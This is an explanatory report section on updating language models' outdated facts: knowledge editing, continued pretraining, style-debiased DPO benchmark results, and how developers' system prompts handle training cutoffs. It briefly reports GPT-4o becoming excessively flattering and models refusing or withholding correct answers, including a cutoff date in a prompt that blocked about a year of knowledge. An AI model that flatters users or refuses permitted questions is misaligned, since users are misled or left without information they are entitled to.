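Developers can put new facts into a model's weights or change how the model answers when a fact may be out of date. Someone has to find out what has changed before developers can add the new facts. To choose a more cautious answer, the model needs only an estimate of how likely it is that a fact has changed, but caution alone doesn't give the user the new fact.

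### Putting new facts into the weights

Training a new model on a corpus with a later end date is the most thorough update, but also the most expensive. Old pages in the new corpus may still make the model more likely to name a previous office-holder than the current one.

Continued pretraining, which means resuming an existing model's training on documents about recent changes, costs less than training a new model. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) lists several problems that earlier researchers found with this method. Models learn new facts slowly and need many examples of each one in different wordings. Training on a small set of documents without rewording them can make a model less accurate. New facts can also interfere with old ones or lead the model to invent more answers.

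One of their experiments shows how much text the method can require. They trained Llama 3 8B on 449 million tokens that software had generated from 265 articles, mostly by explaining in many ways how the people and things in them were related. The model's accuracy on four-choice questions about the articles, answered without access to the articles, rose from 41% to 56%.

Yamamoto and Kawahara separate two conditions for a correct answer:

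P(correct) = P(the fact is in the weights) × P(the model gives it when asked, if it is there).

Continued pretraining mainly raises the first probability. If a model has learned about both coach B and coach C but still answers "B," its second probability is too low.

### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing changes a single fact without training on new documents. The developer specifies a subject, a relationship and a new answer, such as "the team", "coach" and "C". Software then calculates a small change to the weights that makes the new answer more likely. ROME and MEMIT are two well-known methods.

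Editing one fact in a model may not update the facts that follow from it, because the model may have learned those separately. Suppose a developer edits a model to replace Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as UK Prime Minister. If the model also learned directly from news reports that the Prime Minister's wife is Akshata Murty, it may still give her name after the edit. Zhong and colleagues tested for this problem in *MQuAKE*, using chains of linked facts. Edited models could usually recall the new fact but did very badly on questions that depended on it.

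A model that learns a fact may not learn its reverse. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite research in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". A model edited to name C as a team's coach may therefore fail when asked which team C coaches.

Editing can also erase something true. B coached the team from 2020 to 2023, so "B" is the right answer to a question about 2022. If an edit makes the model answer "C" for every year, it corrects the answer about today but introduces an error about 2022. This error isn't an outdated answer, because C didn't coach the team in 2022. Courts and doctors reviewing past cases often need the older fact, as the examples from law and medicine showed.

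### Teaching a model both answers

AToKE, a benchmark Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an updated model can give both the new fact and the old one. Some of its questions specify the period they are about, and others use relative wording. Yamamoto and Kawahara used 8,819 of its changed facts to test a two-stage method on Llama 3.1 8B.

The first stage was continued pretraining. For each change, the researchers generated sentences that gave the old and new facts and the period when each was true, paraphrased each sentence ten times, and added questions and answers. The resulting text averaged about 2,200 tokens per change.

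The second stage used a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred answer was the reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own reply to the same question.

This was a problem because about 85% of the model's own replies were correct and differed from the reference answer only in style. For example, if the reference answer is "C" and the model replies "The coach at that time was C", ordinary DPO makes that correct reply less likely.

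Style-debiased DPO uses another language model to find these pairs. If the model's reply is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If the reply is right, the method reverses the preference and gives the pair a smaller weight, w. Let p be the share of pairs in which the reply is wrong. Then

w = p / (1 − p),

so the total push towards the style of the reference answers is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × w = 0.

When p is 14.8%, w is about 0.17. The effects of style cancel, so the remaining training signal comes from differences in fact. This cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is about the same in every pair.

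The table shows the share of correct answers. METO extends ROME and MEMIT by editing both the old and new facts into the model, each with the period when it was true.

| | New fact, period stated | New fact, relative wording | Old fact, period stated | Old fact, relative wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.464 |
| ROME with METO | 1.000 | 0.789 | 0.203 | 0.163 | 0.538 |
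| MEMIT with METO | 0.864 | 0.741 | 0.303 | 0.243 | 0.538 |
| Llama before training | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.179 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.974 | 0.885 |
| Continued pretraining, then ordinary DPO | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.823 | 0.887 | 0.738 |
| Continued pretraining, then style-debiased DPO | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.982 |

When the question stated the period, the model edited with ROME nearly always gave the new fact but almost never gave the old one. Most of Llama's improvement came from continued pretraining. Style-debiased DPO then raised the overall score from 0.885 to 0.982, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it. The pattern was the same for Qwen3 8B and the smaller Gemma 4 E2B.

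The gap between 0.954 and 0.303 on old facts overstates how much better the method is than weight editing. The editing results come from Yin and colleagues, who used an older model, GPT-J 6B, and a different procedure. Yamamoto and Kawahara also gave their model many paraphrases of each fact.

The 0.954 figure also doesn't show that the model kept old knowledge from its original training. Llama answered only 18% of those questions correctly before the experiment, so it learned most of the old facts from the same text as the new ones. The AToKE scores come from a single training run. GPT-5 mini both sorted the training pairs and graded the final answers.

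All these methods require a list of what has changed, which is why Zhang and Choi call weight updates an incomplete solution. When C leaves, the developer has to notice and update the model again.

### Training a model towards a chosen year

A model that has already learned the newer facts may need only a push to use them. Zhao and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 on answers for 2022 in the work described earlier, compared three ways of doing this:

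- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five examples.
- **Training on one year.** They trained the model on the 2022 answers, with no date in the questions.
- **Training on the latest answer it knew.** For each training question, they worked backwards from 2022 until one of ten sampled answers matched the correct answer for that year. They then trained the model to state the year before giving the answer.

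The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the words of each answer match those of the correct answer. In the last column, an answer gets credit for matching the correct answer from any year since 2000.

| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Training on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Training on the latest answer it knew | 25.7 | 57.9 |

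Prompting worked almost as well as training, but every prompt needs a date and examples. Training on the latest known answer scored slightly lower for 2022 but higher across all years, so it suits a model that should use an older fact when it lacks the newest one. The scores don't measure whether the years stated with the answers were right.

Zhao and colleagues could also shift the model's answers to earlier years. Training it on answers for 2010 raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times what it had been. Of the years they tried, 2019 was the easiest to shift it to.

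Training can also move a model towards a year that nobody chose. When the researchers trained it on Natural Questions, the 2019 benchmark discussed earlier, its answers shifted towards what was true in 2017. They suspect this happened because the benchmark's creators used information from around that time. Developers who use an old dataset to teach a model to answer questions may therefore make its answers more outdated.

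Even a well-chosen year soon passes. A model trained to give 2022 answers will still give them in 2026.

### Five answers to one question

A developer can also change how a model expresses what it knows. Suppose a model's training data ended in September 2025, and a user asks it in August 2026, "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" Alex Chriss was CEO when the data ended, but Enrique Lores took over in March 2026. The table compares how five possible answers would turn out in this case and if Chriss had stayed.

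| Answer | Lores has taken over | Chriss is still in the job |
|---|---|---|
| "Alex Chriss." | False, and the user has no reason to check | True and immediate |
| "As of September 2025, Alex Chriss." | True, but the user still needs the current name | True, but the user may spend time checking |
| "Alex Chriss, but this may be out of date." | Wrong name, with a reason to check | Right name, with unnecessary doubt |
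| "I don't know who has the job now." | No false name, but the user has to look it up | Withholds a correct name |
| The model searches, then answers | True if it finds and uses a current page | The same name, after a delay |

The answer with a date is the only one that names someone from memory and is true in both cases. It also shows the user how old the information is, unlike a general warning. But someone in a hurry may miss the date and assume Chriss is the current chief executive.

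The date can also be wrong, because a model's knowledge of one subject may stop well before its reported cutoff. If the model had learned mainly from pages about Chriss's predecessor, it might give that person's name with "As of September 2025", which would be false. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing a year for each question instead of one for the whole model.

Refusing to answer looks safe, but it can withhold a lot of correct information, as in Zhang and Choi's test of GPT-4.

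### When is a warning worth giving?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer as the best outcome, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. However, a model has to choose how to reply without confirmation that its answer is right.

The best choice depends on the chance q that the fact has changed and on the cost of each outcome. Suppose the user loses the following amounts of time, which are invented but follow OpenAI's ranking:

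| Outcome | Minutes lost |
|---|---|
| Right answer without a warning | 0 |
| Right answer with a warning | 1 |
| No answer | 3 |
| Wrong answer with a warning | 10 |
| Wrong answer without a warning | 50 |

If the answer was right at the cutoff, the expected losses are:

answer without a warning: 50q

answer with a warning: 1(1 − q) + 10q = 1 + 9q

no answer: 3

The unqualified answer is best when q is below about 2.4%, the warning is best from there to about 22%, and declining is best above that. If a fact has a 20% chance of changing each year, the warning becomes the best option about six weeks after the cutoff, and declining becomes the best after about 13 months. A search that took half a minute and always succeeded would be better than all three once q passed 1%, but real searches can fail in the ways described earlier.

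The threshold for giving a warning should be lower for a drug dose than for a quiz question, because an outdated dose could do more harm. In either case, the model needs today's date, the approximate end date of its training data and an estimate of how quickly this kind of fact changes. Zhang and Choi's system for predicting how long facts last was within three years of the true duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a method that always predicted the average.

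A rule that uses only a model's confidence to decide when it should answer also goes out of date. Zhang and Choi set a confidence threshold so that their T5 system was right on 55% of the questions it answered in 2018. With the same threshold, it was right on only 27% in 2021. Setting its confidence to zero for every question whose answer had changed would have raised that to 48%.

Adding a warning to every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. If 5% of a model's answers are outdated, then 5% of the answers with warnings are also outdated. Most people would probably stop checking after finding that 19 out of 20 were fine.

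Selective warnings can be more useful. Suppose the model warns about 20% of its answers, and those answers include 63% of the outdated ones, the share the drift probe caught in the earlier simulation. About 16% of the answers with warnings would be outdated, compared with 2.3% of those without.

Companies also have a commercial reason to limit warnings, because users find them annoying. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other phrases that interrupt a conversation. It is hard to remove unnecessary warnings without also losing those that would prompt someone to check an old fact.

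### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* lists information outdated by a training cutoff as one cause of uncertainty. It asks models to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more clearly when a mistake could cause serious harm. One of its suggested phrases is "If my information is up to date".

OpenAI illustrates this with an example about Paraguay's population. The acceptable reply comes after a web search and begins "As of January 8, 2025", while the unacceptable one presents a figure from the 2022 census as the current population. This guidance has the lowest level of authority in the document, so a company building on the model can override it, even implicitly.

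According to OpenAI, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A model whose training ended before an event can mistake a true report of it for a false premise, as ChatGPT did when it denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro. An instruction to correct false premises could make such errors more common unless the model searches first.

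Anthropic has long asked Claude to answer as someone at its training cutoff would. In a July 2024 system prompt, published on the Chinese-language page *Claude Opus 3 系统提示*, Anthropic gives the current date and tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from the current date. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, described earlier, uses the same idea.

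The 2024 prompt also instructs Claude to leave out its warning about possible hallucination if the information is "likely to exist on the internet many times". Information that appears often is less likely to be invented, but it can still be outdated. Thousands of pages name a former prime minister as the current one, so how often a fact appears is a poor guide to whether it needs a warning that it may be out of date.

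For its current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the main prompt that it uses in some chats with web search off. The instructions for chats with search on may differ. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of two prompts, shows a new "search_first" section near the top of the version from 17 April 2026. If the comparison is accurate, Anthropic gave searching more prominence in that version than in the earlier one.

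For programmers who connect to its models directly, OpenAI recommends search tools to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and current events.

### Do models follow the instructions?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*, its published rules for how they should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, also reports significant gaps. It cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's rules forbid. This example shows that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, but it doesn't measure how models handle outdated facts.

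The evidence about dates is less direct. In the experiments described earlier, instructions about the date often changed only part of a model's behaviour. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro clearly failed to follow the guidance on uncertainty and cutoffs, which OpenAI had published more than two months earlier. But a single reply can't show how often such failures happen.

Developers could test this directly by asking a model about offices whose holders have changed since its cutoff and offices whose holders have not, with search on and off, and counting how often it gives each of the five kinds of answer in the earlier table. The test must include unchanged facts, because otherwise a model that warned about everything would get a perfect score.

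A model can also make errors by following an instruction that contains the wrong date. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt as the source, and would not confirm later facts. Another user reports getting news from the model from as late as June 2025 without a web search. If both accounts are right, the prompt made the model withhold about a year of knowledge.

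*Stealth Model Swap?*, another discussion on the forum, reports the same June 2024 date for GPT-5.5. Participants disagreed about whether to believe the model's own statement, and models are often wrong about their cutoffs. But the first report also blames text that OpenAI adds to every request, even when programmers write their own system prompts.

Supplying the current date automatically helps people who forget to include it, but it makes the model's behaviour harder to test. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes how a programmer who wants to test how a model answers as of an earlier day may have to work around a second date that OpenAI has already put in the prompt.
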